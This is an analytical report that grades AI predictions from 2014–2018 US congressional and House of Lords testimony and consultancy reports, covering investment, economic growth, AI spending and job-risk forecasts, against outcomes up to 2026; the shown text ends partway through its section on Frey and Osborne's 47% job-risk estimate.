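# AI predictions in legislative testimony and consultancy reports, 2014 to 2018, and how they turned out

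## Which predictions are scored, and how

Between 2014 and 2018, consultancies, technology companies, researchers and politicians made many public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). They gave figures and dates for what AI would add to economic growth, the jobs it would remove or create, self-driving cars and the future of doctors. Legislators in the United States and Britain heard many of these predictions as testimony and repeated some in their own speeches. Most of the dates have passed, so we can compare each prediction with what had happened by December 2026 and assess which speakers, and which kinds of claim, deserved belief.

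### Why legislators were hearing about AI

According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, part of a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University, speakers in the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments rarely mentioned AI or machine learning (programs that learn from data) before 2016. Mentions in the two parliaments peaked in 2018. In the US Congress of 2017 and 2018, the number of bills, committee reports and research-service reports that used AI terms rose more than tenfold.

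In October 2016, the White House published a report on AI with 23 policy recommendations, which helped prompt the Senate Commerce Committee's first AI hearing seven weeks later. The committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) cites the report. Rivalry with other countries also prompted the hearing. *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*, from the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, reports that senators asked whether China or Russia might overtake the United States and that witnesses asked for more federal money for basic research. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) also records that all of the witnesses wanted that money. People asking for funds have a reason to forecast that their field will soon produce useful results.

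At a House hearing in June 2018, Representative Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, complained of hearing "widely varying predictions about AI's impact on jobs". Nobody at the time could tell which predictions to trust.

The sample draws on these hearings and on one British inquiry:

- 25 May 2016, Joint Economic Committee of Congress, "The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation". Members wanted to know what automation would do to growth and employment.
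- 30 November 2016, Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". This was a broad overview of the technology, its policy implications and its effects on commerce. Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, the written testimony of a cofounder of the AI company OpenAI, called it an "important first opportunity" for senators to understand the subject.
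- 14 February 2017, House subcommittee on digital commerce and consumer protection, "Self-Driving Cars: Road to Deployment". Carmakers and researchers explained what stood between test vehicles and ordinary roads.
- 12 December 2017, Senate subcommittee on communications and technology. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), has a subtitle that gives the purpose: the building blocks of machine learning and AI.
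- 26 June 2018, two House science subcommittees sitting together. The charter in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018) sets out the aim, which was to understand the state of the technology and the difference between narrow and general AI.
- June 2017 to April 2018, House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Lords asked the committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI.

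### What gets into the sample

A claim qualifies if a witness, legislator, consultancy or company officer put it on record between 2014 and 2018 and it includes a date or a quantity. Many of the best-known figures came from consultancies' reports and company announcements, and legislators learned of them second-hand.

The sample includes a few famous claims that fail this test, because they show what makes a prediction impossible to check. In a typical case, Brockman told senators in November 2016 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, could be "ten to a hundred years away". Arrival in either 2027 or 2115 would fit that range.

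These predictions are not a random sample, and the selection probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. People requote bold predictions, especially the ones that failed. An analyst who correctly forecast modest growth in a dull category of software in 2016 attracted little later attention. There may be a smaller bias in the other direction, because predictions with a clear number and a public yardstick are easier to include, and speakers willing to make them may also have been more careful. It is hard to say how much this offsets the first bias.

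The claims also overlap, so many misses in one industry may reflect a single shared mistake. If self-driving cars in general came late, ten companies' launch dates fail together, and we learn much less from those ten misses than we would from ten unrelated ones.

### Grades

Resolution means deciding whether a prediction came true, using evidence available after the due date. A hit scores 1 point, a partial hit 0.5 and a miss 0.

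A prediction earns a partial grade, worth half a point, if a substantial part of it came true. For example, one of two stated quantities may have been right, or the predicted event may have happened in a narrower form than the speaker described. Predicting the right direction is not enough, because nearly everyone in these years predicted more AI, more investment in it and more cars with some automation. A forecaster who predicted growth but was far off on the amount told listeners little that they didn't already believe.

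Predictions dated after December 2026 are "not yet due". They are marked on track or off track but are not counted in the hit rates. "Cannot be scored" covers claims with no date, no measurable quantity, or no observable outcome to compare them with. A group's hit rate is the sum of its grades divided by the number of its claims that were both due and scorable. For example, four hits, two partials and four misses give 5 points out of 10, or 50%.

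All of these grades are judgements, and a grader who knows the outcome can be tempted to choose the definition that gives the more striking result. The best protection is to decide what a claim meant before looking at the figures, by reading its words as its first audience would have understood them.

### Four wordings

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the November 2016 hearing. The Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reproduces his opening speech, which is a good example because it includes very different sorts of claim within a few sentences. Cruz said many believed that there might be no single technology that would shape the world more in the next 50 years. He said the consultancy Accenture had found that AI "could double annual economic growth rates by 2035", and that the market research firm Forrester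 predicted there "will be" a huge rise in investment the following year. All three claims have a date, but only the last two have something to measure, and Accenture's "could" is a much weaker commitment than Forrester's "will be".

The claims in the sample are sorted by wording. A plan is a speaker's statement of what their own organisation will do by a date. Representative Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, made one in June 2018 when she told colleagues that she would introduce a bill that day to direct a federal agency to support AI development. Carmakers' launch dates, set years ahead, are also plans. Planners know things outsiders do not and control some of the result, but they also have customers and shareholders to please.

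An outside prediction, such as the Forrester forecast, is a statement of what will happen by a given date, made by someone who does not control the outcome.

A potential claim describes what AI could do, without committing to whether it will, so strictly no later event can refute it. But listeners will take a percentage and a year as a forecast, and legislators did quote such figures as forecasts. Where a potential claim has a date and a quantity, the grade therefore records whether the potential became real. These claims are kept in a separate class so that their results don't count against people who said "will".

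A lower bound is a statement that something is not ready, or will not happen before a certain date. Comstock's remark in the same speech that AGI was "decades away" is one. A speaker can get many lower bounds right just by being pessimistic, because on any given date most imaginable technologies have not arrived. A lower bound is therefore impressive only when other informed people were predicting the opposite.

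### How late

A product that arrived one year late and a product that never arrived both count as misses, which discards a lot of information. The delay factor recovers some of it. It is the time an event took divided by the time the speaker forecast, both measured from the date of the prediction. A factor of 2 means the event took twice as long as forecast.

If a predicted event has still not happened, its delay factor is a minimum, which rises until the event occurs. For example, if a company promised in December 2016 to sell a product within three years and had not done so by December 2026, the delay factor is at least 3.3, or ten years divided by three.

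### Why hit rates have to stand in for calibration

Forecasters who state probabilities have a standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that then fails scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Had the event happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens.

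Because the gap is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event is 60% likely. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 90% to sound authoritative, it rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%.

Calibration is the match between how confidently people make claims and how often the claims come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen.

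Almost no claim in the sample states a probability. Witnesses said "will", "could" or "we expect", so this report uses hit rates by class instead of a strict measure of calibration. Hit rates can still reveal overconfidence. If every flat "will" is read as a probability of 100%, each miss scores 1 and each hit scores 0, so the average Brier score is the share of claims that missed. That reading is harsh, since a speaker who says "will" may mean 80%. Still, if only half of the claims in a confidently worded class came true, the speakers were overconfident on any ordinary understanding of "will".

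### A worked example: the 300% investment forecast

Cruz told the subcommittee that Forrester expected a "greater than 300 percent increase in investment in artificial intelligence" in 2017 compared with 2016. The figure almost certainly came from *Predictions 2017: Artificial Intelligence will Drive the Insights Revolution*, a set of predictions by the Forrester analyst James McCormick. Microsoft's *16 Startling Statistics Forecasting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites the set by title for another figure.

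The wording already varied. CIO New Zealand's account of McCormick's report has investments in AI that "will triple", while BigDATAwire's *AI Platforms Seen Emerging in 2017* (2016), which appeared four weeks before the hearing, reports that AI spending will triple. Tripling is an increase of 200%, whereas an increase of 300% means four times as much. People often confuse the two, and it matters little here who did so first, because both versions have to be checked against the outcome.

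The time spans of predictions also changed as they were repeated. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* (2016) turned Cruz's sentence into a prediction by scientists about "the next few years". By the time Geospatial World published *Investment in AI projected to triple by 2020*, Forrester's one-year forecast had become a forecast for three or four years.

Whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as investment. It could mean the money that investors and acquirers put into AI companies. The widest such series, in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), covers acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and share offerings. The data firm CB Insights counted only funding for AI startups. MIT Technology Review reported growth of 141% from that count, while Scribani (2018), writing for the World Economic Forum, gave the same 2017 total but growth of 144%.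 BigDATAwire's *VC Firms Invest Heavily in AI, Pushing Hype Bubble Bigger* (2018) includes a still narrower count, of venture capital, by CB Insights and the accountancy firm PwC. Investment could also mean what customers pay for AI products, which the market research firm IDC (2017) estimated in September 2017.

| Measure | 2016 | 2017 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate deals in AI companies (AI Index) | $33.8bn | $53.7bn | 59% |
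| Startup funding (CB Insights, in MIT Technology Review) | about $6.3bn | $15.2bn | 141% |
| Venture capital (PwC and CB Insights, in BigDATAwire) | $3.9bn | $5.0bn | 28% |
| Customers' spending on AI systems (IDC) | about $7.5bn | $12.0bn | 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from the 2017 totals and the growth rates. Growth ranges from 28% to 141%, a fivefold spread for what a newspaper reader would take to be one fact. None of the four growth rates reaches 200%.

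Cruz's version might be a hit if only acquisitions are counted. The Economist's *Google leads in the race to dominate artificial intelligence* (2017) cites $21.3 billion of AI mergers and acquisitions in 2017 up to early December, about 26 times the 2015 amount, but gives no figure for 2016. If the rise was even over the two years, deals grew about fivefold in each, which would be enough for a hit. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the AI Index figures, notes that they leave out companies' internal research, their capital spending and all publicly traded companies. No series captures what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent in-house on AI in 2017, which outsiders could not separate from their other spending and which may have been the larger part of all AI investment that year.

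Forrester's later publications do not settle the question. In a post on its technology market figures, Forrester put spending on AI at "probably less than a billion dollars for 2017", a twelfth of IDC's estimate or less, and explained that most AI would reach customers hidden inside other software. The post has no figure for 2016. Forrester's *Predictions 2018* (2017) declared that the firm's 2017 predictions about AI as a spark for change had come true, because the share of surveyed firms investing in AI had risen from 40% to 51%. That increase is real, but it measures how many firms were investing rather than how much, and a precise prediction scored by a looser measure will nearly always pass.

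Even the best measure of investment is revised between editions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts corporate investment in 2020 at $67.9 billion, up 40% on 2019. The 2025 edition puts it at $221.9 billion, up 115%. According to the AI Index, its data supplier keeps adding companies to the database, which can raise the totals for past years. The 59% growth figure for 2017 could therefore change again. For the forecast to be right, however, a revision would have to raise the 2017 total from $54 billion to more than $101 billion without changing the 2016 total.

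The prediction is a miss because "investment in artificial intelligence", to a senator or a listener, means more than acquisitions, and every broader count fell well short of both tripling and quadrupling within the year Forrester allowed. On the AI Index series, investment reached $103.3 billion in 2019, more than three times its 2016 level, and passed four times that level in 2020. The delay factor is therefore 3 for tripling and 4 for quadrupling, the version Cruz quoted. The garbled retelling, that investment would triple by 2020, was more accurate than the original, since investment had already tripled by 2019.

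AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017), drawing on CB Insights, found that startup funding had grown more than eightfold over the five years to the end of 2016, or about 50% a year. Extending that trend would have given a closer forecast for 2017, when growth was 59% by two of the four measures.

Forrester analysts also made a gloomier prediction that winter than the one Cruz quoted. Vanian (2017), in *Politics Lowers Forrester’s Corporate Tech Spending Forecast for 2017*, reported their view that ordinary businesses, as opposed to internet giants, would probably see no benefit from AI until after 2018. This lower bound on the date held up fairly well. In the firm's 2017 survey, 55% of companies had no tangible business results from AI yet, and Forrester's *Predictions 2019* (2018) described another year of experiments without meaningful results.

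Each case ends with a table in the form below. The source column lists whoever made the claim and, where it matters, whoever repeated it to legislators. The year is that of the statement. Direction of error is "too high" or "too low" for quantities and "too early" or "too late" for dates. "Too early" means the speaker expected the event sooner than it came. Delay factors go in the same column.

| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
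|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2017 will be more than 300% above 2016 | Forrester, quoted by Sen. Cruz | 2016 | Outside prediction | End of 2017 | Miss (0) | Too high; delay factor 4 |

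## Economic growth: the forecasts of Accenture, PwC and McKinsey

Senator Cruz also used an Accenture forecast that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035, a much longer horizon than the single year covered by the Forrester forecast he quoted in the same speech. Two witnesses at the November 2016 hearing used the Accenture figure too. One of them, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, cited Accenture at the end of his written testimony, saying that AI "has the potential to double economic growth rates by 2035", and argued that the United States therefore had to lead in developing it.

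Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same Accenture report. Moore (2016) cited "some economists" as saying that AI might add as much as 2 percentage points to the yearly growth of gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy) by 2035, and his footnote cites page 19 of the report. The chairman and two experts whom senators heard agree about growth were therefore all repeating one forecast.

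### From "potential" to "predicts"

Mark Purdy, who ran economic research at Accenture, and Paul Daugherty, its chief technology officer, compared growth with and without AI in 12 rich countries in *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*. They concluded that AI "has the potential to double" the countries' growth rates. Brockman repeated that wording. Moore hedged further with "perhaps" and, alongside the figure, cited other economists' warning about inequality and middle-income jobs.

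The original is less cautious than its best-known sentence, and anyone quoting it could find wording for either a firm forecast or a mere possibility. On the page that Moore cited, Purdy and Daugherty wrote that Accenture research "forecasts" a rise in US growth from 2.6% to 4.6% in 2035, and that AI "will accelerate" growth in Japan. Accenture's press release (2016) has "poised to double" in its headline and "could double" in its first sentence. A year later, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee that Accenture "predicts" that AI "could" add 2 points to US growth.

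"Double" was also imprecise. In the forecast, US growth rises from 2.6% to 4.6%, a factor of 1.8, and British growth from 2.5% to 3.9%, a factor of 1.6. Japan's growth more than triples, but from only 0.8%. The unweighted average across the 12 countries rises from about 1.7% to 3.2%, a factor of 1.9. That is close enough to double for a headline, but senators were asking about the United States, where doubling would have meant 5.2%.

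### How Accenture reached two extra points

Accenture built the forecast with Frontier Economics, a consultancy. Purdy and Daugherty began with a growth model by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and treated all work as a long row of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. The calculation then went roughly as follows:

- They estimated what share of tasks machines could do in each industry and country, drawing on a 2013 study of automatable jobs by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University.
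- They halved that share, on the assumption that by 2035 businesses would use 50% of the technical potential.
- They adjusted the result for each country's ability to absorb new technology, judged by its digital infrastructure, regulation and investment. The United States had the top score.
- They assumed that total employment would stay constant in the long run, so that people whose tasks went to machines would do other work.

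Purdy and Daugherty called the 50% "reasonable" but gave no evidence for it. Frontier Economics wrote in its own summary, *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*, that the productivity gains would come "if adoption of these technologies takes hold firmly". None of the three speakers at the hearing mentioned that condition.

The choice that mattered most was about economic theory. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes existing workers and machines more productive. They call this a rise in total factor productivity, meaning output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Purdy and Daugherty argued that AI is different because it can act as a new workforce and can improve with use, so they added it to the model as a separate factor of production. They published US results for both treatments:

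| US output in 2035 | Billions of dollars | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 23,835 | |
| With AI as an ordinary productivity improvement | 24,732 | 3.8% |
| With AI as a new factor of production | 32,140 | 35% |

Almost nine-tenths of Accenture's forecast gain comes from counting AI as a new kind of input. Under the usual treatment, AI would add about 0.2 points a year to US growth from 2016 to 2035. Nobody at the Senate hearing mentioned that estimate. In 2016, Purdy and Daugherty's argument for the new input was a conjecture about future machines. It may still prove right, since software that does whole jobs would behave more like extra workers than like better tools.

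The table also contains a more demanding forecast, that AI will make US output 35% higher in 2035. This would require AI to add an average of 1.6 percentage points to annual growth from 2016. If the boost instead rose steadily from zero to 2 points, output would be only about 20% higher. The 35% forecast therefore requires most of the effect to arrive almost immediately, whereas growth needs to reach 4.6% only by 2035.

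### PwC's $15.7 trillion

PwC published the most widely repeated forecast in June 2017. In *Sizing the prize*, it forecast that AI would raise world GDP in 2030 by up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion at 2016 prices. PwC explained its method eight months later in a technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). Without new AI, it expected world output to rise from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, and the $15.7 trillion is about 14% of the 2030 figure.

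A percentage gain in the level of output sounds larger than the growth that produces it. From 2017 to 2030 is 13 years, so the extra growth per year is

1.14^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 0.010

or about 1 point. The baseline implies world growth of 3.0% a year, and AI raises it to about 4.0%.

PwC put two effects of AI into a model of the world economy that tracks trade, prices and spending between regions. For the first, productivity, its economists used past data to estimate how much output per hour rises when a business uses more AI per worker, then multiplied this by their forecast of how much AI businesses would buy. They had only 10 to 15 years of data for the trend in spending on AI that assists workers, and used the estimate whether or not it was statistically significant. They had no figures for China on which jobs machines could do, so they used South Korea's.

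The second effect, on consumers, accounts for $9.1 trillion of the total. PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer collected nearly 300 uses of AI and scored them from 1 to 5 on how far they would improve or personalise products. To convert the scores into money, PwC used survey evidence that customers would pay about 25% more for personalised goods. For quality, it asked its own UK economists for the smallest benefit they could reasonably attach to each score. More than half of the total therefore depends on expert opinion about products that mostly did not exist.

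The model also assumes that new firms can enter markets as easily as they could in 2017. Much of the consumer gain comes from competition by these firms lowering prices, and PwC acknowledged that this might not happen if a few companies kept control of the data.

PwC tested its result in three ways. If AI's effect on product quality was 35% smaller, the 2030 gain fell only to $15.2 trillion. If businesses adopted AI later but then faster, the gain was $14.2 trillion, and if they took an extra ten years to reach the expected level of use, it was $11.2 trillion, or 9.8% of GDP. PwC called the last figure the minimum across its scenarios. But none of the tests lowered the central estimate of how much AI raises productivity, so the range omits one of the larger possible sources of error.

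Legislators in the sample quoted Accenture rather than the much lower forecasts that existed. PwC's survey of earlier work includes one of these, a 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, with funding from Facebook. It put the total worldwide effect over ten years at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion, an average of less than half of 1% of world output a year.

### McKinsey's $13 trillion

McKinsey published several forecasts that are easy to mix up. In December 2017 Castro told senators that, by McKinsey's estimate, automating knowledge work with AI "will generate" $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion of economic value by 2025. McKinsey had published those figures in 2013 as potential value, and they included benefits to users that GDP leaves out, such as time saved.

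In January 2017, McKinsey's economists estimated that automation could raise growth by 0.8% to 1.4% a year over about 50 years. They wanted to know whether automation could make up for slower workforce growth as populations age. According to PwC's summary, they did not say whether this growth would be in addition to the usual trend or part of it.

McKinsey's *Notes from the AI Frontier* (September 2018) estimates that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, the closest forecast to PwC's. McKinsey equated this to 16% of world output at the time, or about 1.2 points of growth a year. Its economists simulated how companies adopt five groups of technology: computer vision, language processing, virtual assistants, software that automates office routines, and advanced machine learning. In the average simulation, about 70% of companies had adopted at least one of the five by 2030,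 but fewer than half had fully absorbed all of them.

McKinsey expected AI's contribution to growth to start small because companies would first have to pay for equipment, training and reorganisation. The yearly contribution might be three or more times as large by 2030 as in the first five years. This makes the forecast more believable than one that assumed steady gains, but harder to test before the end of the decade.

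McKinsey's total of $13 trillion and PwC's of $15.7 trillion are similar, but the firms disagree about where the gains come from, so the totals don't independently confirm each other. McKinsey derived its total mainly from what companies do. PwC attributed $6.6 trillion to productivity gains and the rest, more than half of its total, to consumer demand.

### Why 2030 will not settle the matter

All three are counterfactual forecasts, meaning predictions of the difference between the world with AI and an imagined world without it. In symbols, the gain is

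A = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is output with AI and Y₀ is output without it. Statisticians will measure Y₁ in 2030. Nobody will ever measure Y₀.

World output in 2030 cannot by itself show whether PwC's forecast was right. If output is $114 trillion at 2016 prices, PwC's figure for a world without new AI, a critic could conclude that AI had added nothing. PwC could reply that AI had added $15.7 trillion and that the pandemic, wars and tariffs had reduced output by the same amount. PwC anticipated this difficulty in *Sizing the prize*, which includes a box headed "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction".

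It is unclear how much the economy would have grown without AI. PwC based its estimate on historical average growth, which already includes the effects of computers, the internet and early machine learning. AI might only replace those older sources of growth as they fade, and PwC conceded that it was very difficult to separate this from growth above the historical average. PwC claimed only that AI would raise the level of output by 2030, whereas Accenture claimed a lasting rise in growth rates.

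Accenture's forecast is also weak because it gives a growth rate for a single year, which can reflect events unrelated to AI. The US economy shrank by about 2% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021. If Purdy and Daugherty had chosen 2021 as their target year, growth would have easily exceeded their 4.6% forecast because of the recovery from the pandemic.

Some claims cannot be tested even to this extent. In June 2018 Brockman told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that applications such as self-driving cars had "the potential to add trillions of dollars to US GDP", but he gave no date.

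### Growth so far

Actual growth can still show whether the forecasts are plausible. On World Bank figures, world output grew by between 2.5% and 3% a year from 2016 to 2024, after inflation and at market exchange rates, which is below PwC's baseline of 3.0% before any gain from AI. US growth averaged about 2.5% over the same years and was a little above 2% in 2025, close to Accenture's 2.6% for a world without AI. British growth averaged little more than 1%, less than half of Accenture's no-AI rate. An unusually strong 2026 would change a ten-year average by only one or two tenths of a percentage point.

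Britain shows the limits of this evidence, since its weak growth surely owes more to the pandemic, energy prices and leaving the European Union than to any failure of AI. Productivity is a more direct measure of AI's effect. US output per hour outside farming rose by about 2% a year from 2016 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than in the first half of the 2010s, when the rate was below 1%, but roughly the same as the average since 1947. Part of the improvement came before businesses had chatbots. These figures are consistent with a modest contribution from AI, but hardly with an extra percentage point every year since 2017 on top of normal growth.

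In its technical report, PwC expected businesses to start adopting AI much faster around 2021 or 2022. It also expected the productivity effect in North America to grow almost immediately and peak around 2025.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks businesses with at least ten employees whether they use AI. About 8% did in both 2021 and 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In the United States, the Census Bureau found that 3.7% of businesses used AI in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. In his 2017 testimony, Castro had urged the bureau to track AI as it had once tracked rural electrification.

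The sharp rise therefore came about two years later than PwC predicted, a delay factor of about 1.5. The second prediction also fails, because an effect on productivity is very unlikely to have peaked in 2025, when most American businesses had not yet started using the technology. The two misses have the same cause and are little more than one mistake about timing.

McKinsey's forecast that 70% of companies would use AI by 2030 has fared better. In its own 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, but people who answer a consultancy's survey about AI tend to work for large organisations with an interest in it. Official counts are a fairer test, because a legislator would have taken "70% of companies" to mean companies in general. More than half of the EU's large businesses used AI by 2025, and the share among all EU businesses rose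 by almost half in a year. The forecast is on track, although a company can count as an adopter after using one chatbot for one purpose.

### Estimates of what AI has added

Economists have tried to estimate AI's contribution from the tasks upward, which avoids having to explain the whole economy. The best-known cautious attempt is by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His basic formula is

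productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants suggested labour cost savings of about 27%, which he converted to 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

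Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low. His cost savings come from experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier, and later systems can do more tasks and do them better. He also left out entirely new products and any speeding up of science. But doubling both numbers in his formula raises the gain only to 2.6%, less than a fifth of PwC's 14%. For a gain of 14%, AI would have to save 30% of costs on nearly half of all the work in the economy, or bring large benefits that the formula leaves out.

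### Could the gains come late?

Weak results in the early 2020s were arguably to be expected. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve". Companies that adopt a general technology first spend heavily on training, data and new ways of working. Statisticians record this spending but mostly miss the know-how it creates, so measured productivity looks poor at first and rises later. Electricity is the usual precedent. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained most from electric motors in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors.

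The adoption figures are consistent with this explanation. If most businesses began to use AI only after 2023, and few have yet reorganised around it, then growth up to 2025 is weak evidence of how large the gain will eventually be. The slow start in McKinsey's forecast and PwC's "delayed revolution" scenario both allow for a similar delay.

The forecasts leave little room for further delay. Suppose AI had raised world output by 1% by the end of 2026, which is generous by Acemoglu's standard. To reach 14% by 2030, it would have to add about 3 percentage points to growth in each of the next four years, roughly doubling world growth. Even PwC's slow scenario of 9.8% would need about 2 points a year. If AI had already added 3%, reaching 14% would take about 2.6 points a year. Such rates are conceivable if AI soon automates much of research and office work, but power supplies, regulation, construction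 and the habits of large organisations would all have to change within four years.

PwC's *Value in motion*, published in 2025, modelled AI together with the effects of climate change. In the most favourable case, AI raised world output by about 15 percentage points by 2035, nearly the same gain that PwC had forecast in 2017 for 2030.

Accenture's forecast runs to 2035, which leaves it more time than the other two. A late boom could still bring US growth to the predicted 4.6% in that year, even if growth is slow until then. The predicted 35% gain in the level of output is much harder to reach, because US growth would have to be close to 6% a year from 2027 to make up for the slow start. All three growth forecasts are off track, though this is less clear for Accenture's growth rate than for the others.

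### A forecast with a short date: IDC's $57.6 billion

Predictions of AI spending are easier to check than predictions of AI's effect on growth, because checking them doesn't require estimating what would have happened without AI. In June 2018 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and cofounder of the education charity AI4ALL, cited an IDC spending forecast in written testimony to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. It predicted that spending on AI would rise from $12 billion in 2017 to $57.6 billion by 2021, which is growth of 48% a year. IDC had already lowered its 2021 forecast to $52.2 billion in March 2018.

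Other IDC forecasts defined the AI market differently, though a listener could easily have taken them all for one series. Castro had told senators that, according to IDC, the market for AI that analyses unstructured data, such as text and images, would reach $40 billion by 2020. PwC's technical report cites an IDC forecast of almost $50 billion in AI revenues for the same year.

IDC's later publications give at least three figures for global AI spending in 2021. In August 2020 it estimated that year's spending at $50.1 billion and expected growth of about 20% a year, which implies about $60 billion for 2021. A year later it put 2021 spending at $85.3 billion. That same summer it valued the whole AI market at $341.8 billion, which includes ordinary business software with some AI in it, including programs that would still work without it.

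| What IDC counted | Spending in 2021 | Compared with $57.6bn | Grade on this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems, on the 2020 forecast | about $60bn | 4% higher | Hit |
| AI spending, on the 2021 estimate | $85.3bn | 48% higher | Hit as a minimum, partial as an exact figure |
| The whole AI market, including software with some AI in it | $341.8bn | 5.9 times as much | Miss |

IDC cannot have been forecasting the widest count, because spending in 2017 would have been far more than the $12 billion in Li's testimony if ordinary business software were included. On either of the other two counts, spending reached $57.6 billion by 2021, as Li told the House it would. The forecast was correct and, if anything, too low.

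IDC's forecast succeeded partly because IDC was extending a trend in its own data by four years and also decides what to count. Accenture and PwC do not have this advantage, because their forecasts depend on national statistics. Still, a legislator who relied on IDC's figure in 2018 would have been well informed about how quickly the market would grow, though not about what buyers would gain from it.

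The table below lists McKinsey's 2025 figure for knowledge work as unscorable because no statistical office measures the value it describes. The figure was very probably too high, since it is about 5% of world output, several times what Acemoglu's method would allow for a whole decade.

| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could double the growth rates of 12 rich economies | Accenture, quoted by Sen. Cruz and Brockman | 2016 | Potential claim | 2035 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
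| AI could add 2 points to yearly US growth | Accenture, quoted by Moore and Castro | 2016 | Potential claim | 2035 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| US output will be 35% higher because of AI | Accenture | 2016 | Potential claim | 2035 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| World output could be up to 14% ($15.7 trillion) higher because of AI | PwC | 2017 | Potential claim | 2030 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
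| Businesses will begin to take up AI much faster around 2021 or 2022 | PwC | 2018 | Outside prediction | End of 2022 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor about 1.5 |
| AI's effect on North American productivity will peak around 2025 | PwC | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too early; delay factor at least 1.2 |
| AI will generate $5.2–6.7 trillion of value in knowledge work | McKinsey, quoted by Castro | 2017 | Outside prediction as quoted; potential claim in the original | 2025 | Cannot be scored | Probably too high |
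| AI could add about $13 trillion to world output | McKinsey | 2018 | Potential claim | 2030 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |
| About 70% of companies may use at least one kind of AI | McKinsey | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2030 | Not yet due; on track | None so far |
| Self-driving cars and similar applications could add trillions of dollars to US GDP | Brockman | 2018 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
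| AI spending will reach $57.6 billion | IDC, quoted by Li | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2021 | Hit (1) | Too low |

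## Jobs at risk: "47 percent" and "half of all work activities"

The Oxford study that Accenture used in its growth forecast, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), is better known for estimating that 47% of US jobs, about 65 million, were at high risk of computerisation. The study appeared just before the period covered here, but members of Congress were quoting it in 2016 and 2017.

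In January 2017 McKinsey published a similar-sounding finding, that machines could do about half of all work activities. Economists working for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had estimated in 2016 that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

### How 70 labels became 47%

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. With machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment of the day could do every task, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose occupations whose labels they felt sure about. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reports that 37 of the 70 received a 1.

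To extend the labels to 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables for abilities that machines lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. A statistical classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these variables went together with the labels. It then gave every occupation a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Here f is a number that the classifier computes from the nine variables. An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. The classifier gave telemarketers a probability of 99% and recreational therapists 0.3%. Frey and Osborne called occupations with a probability of 70% or more "high risk", and these accounted for 47% of employment in 2010.

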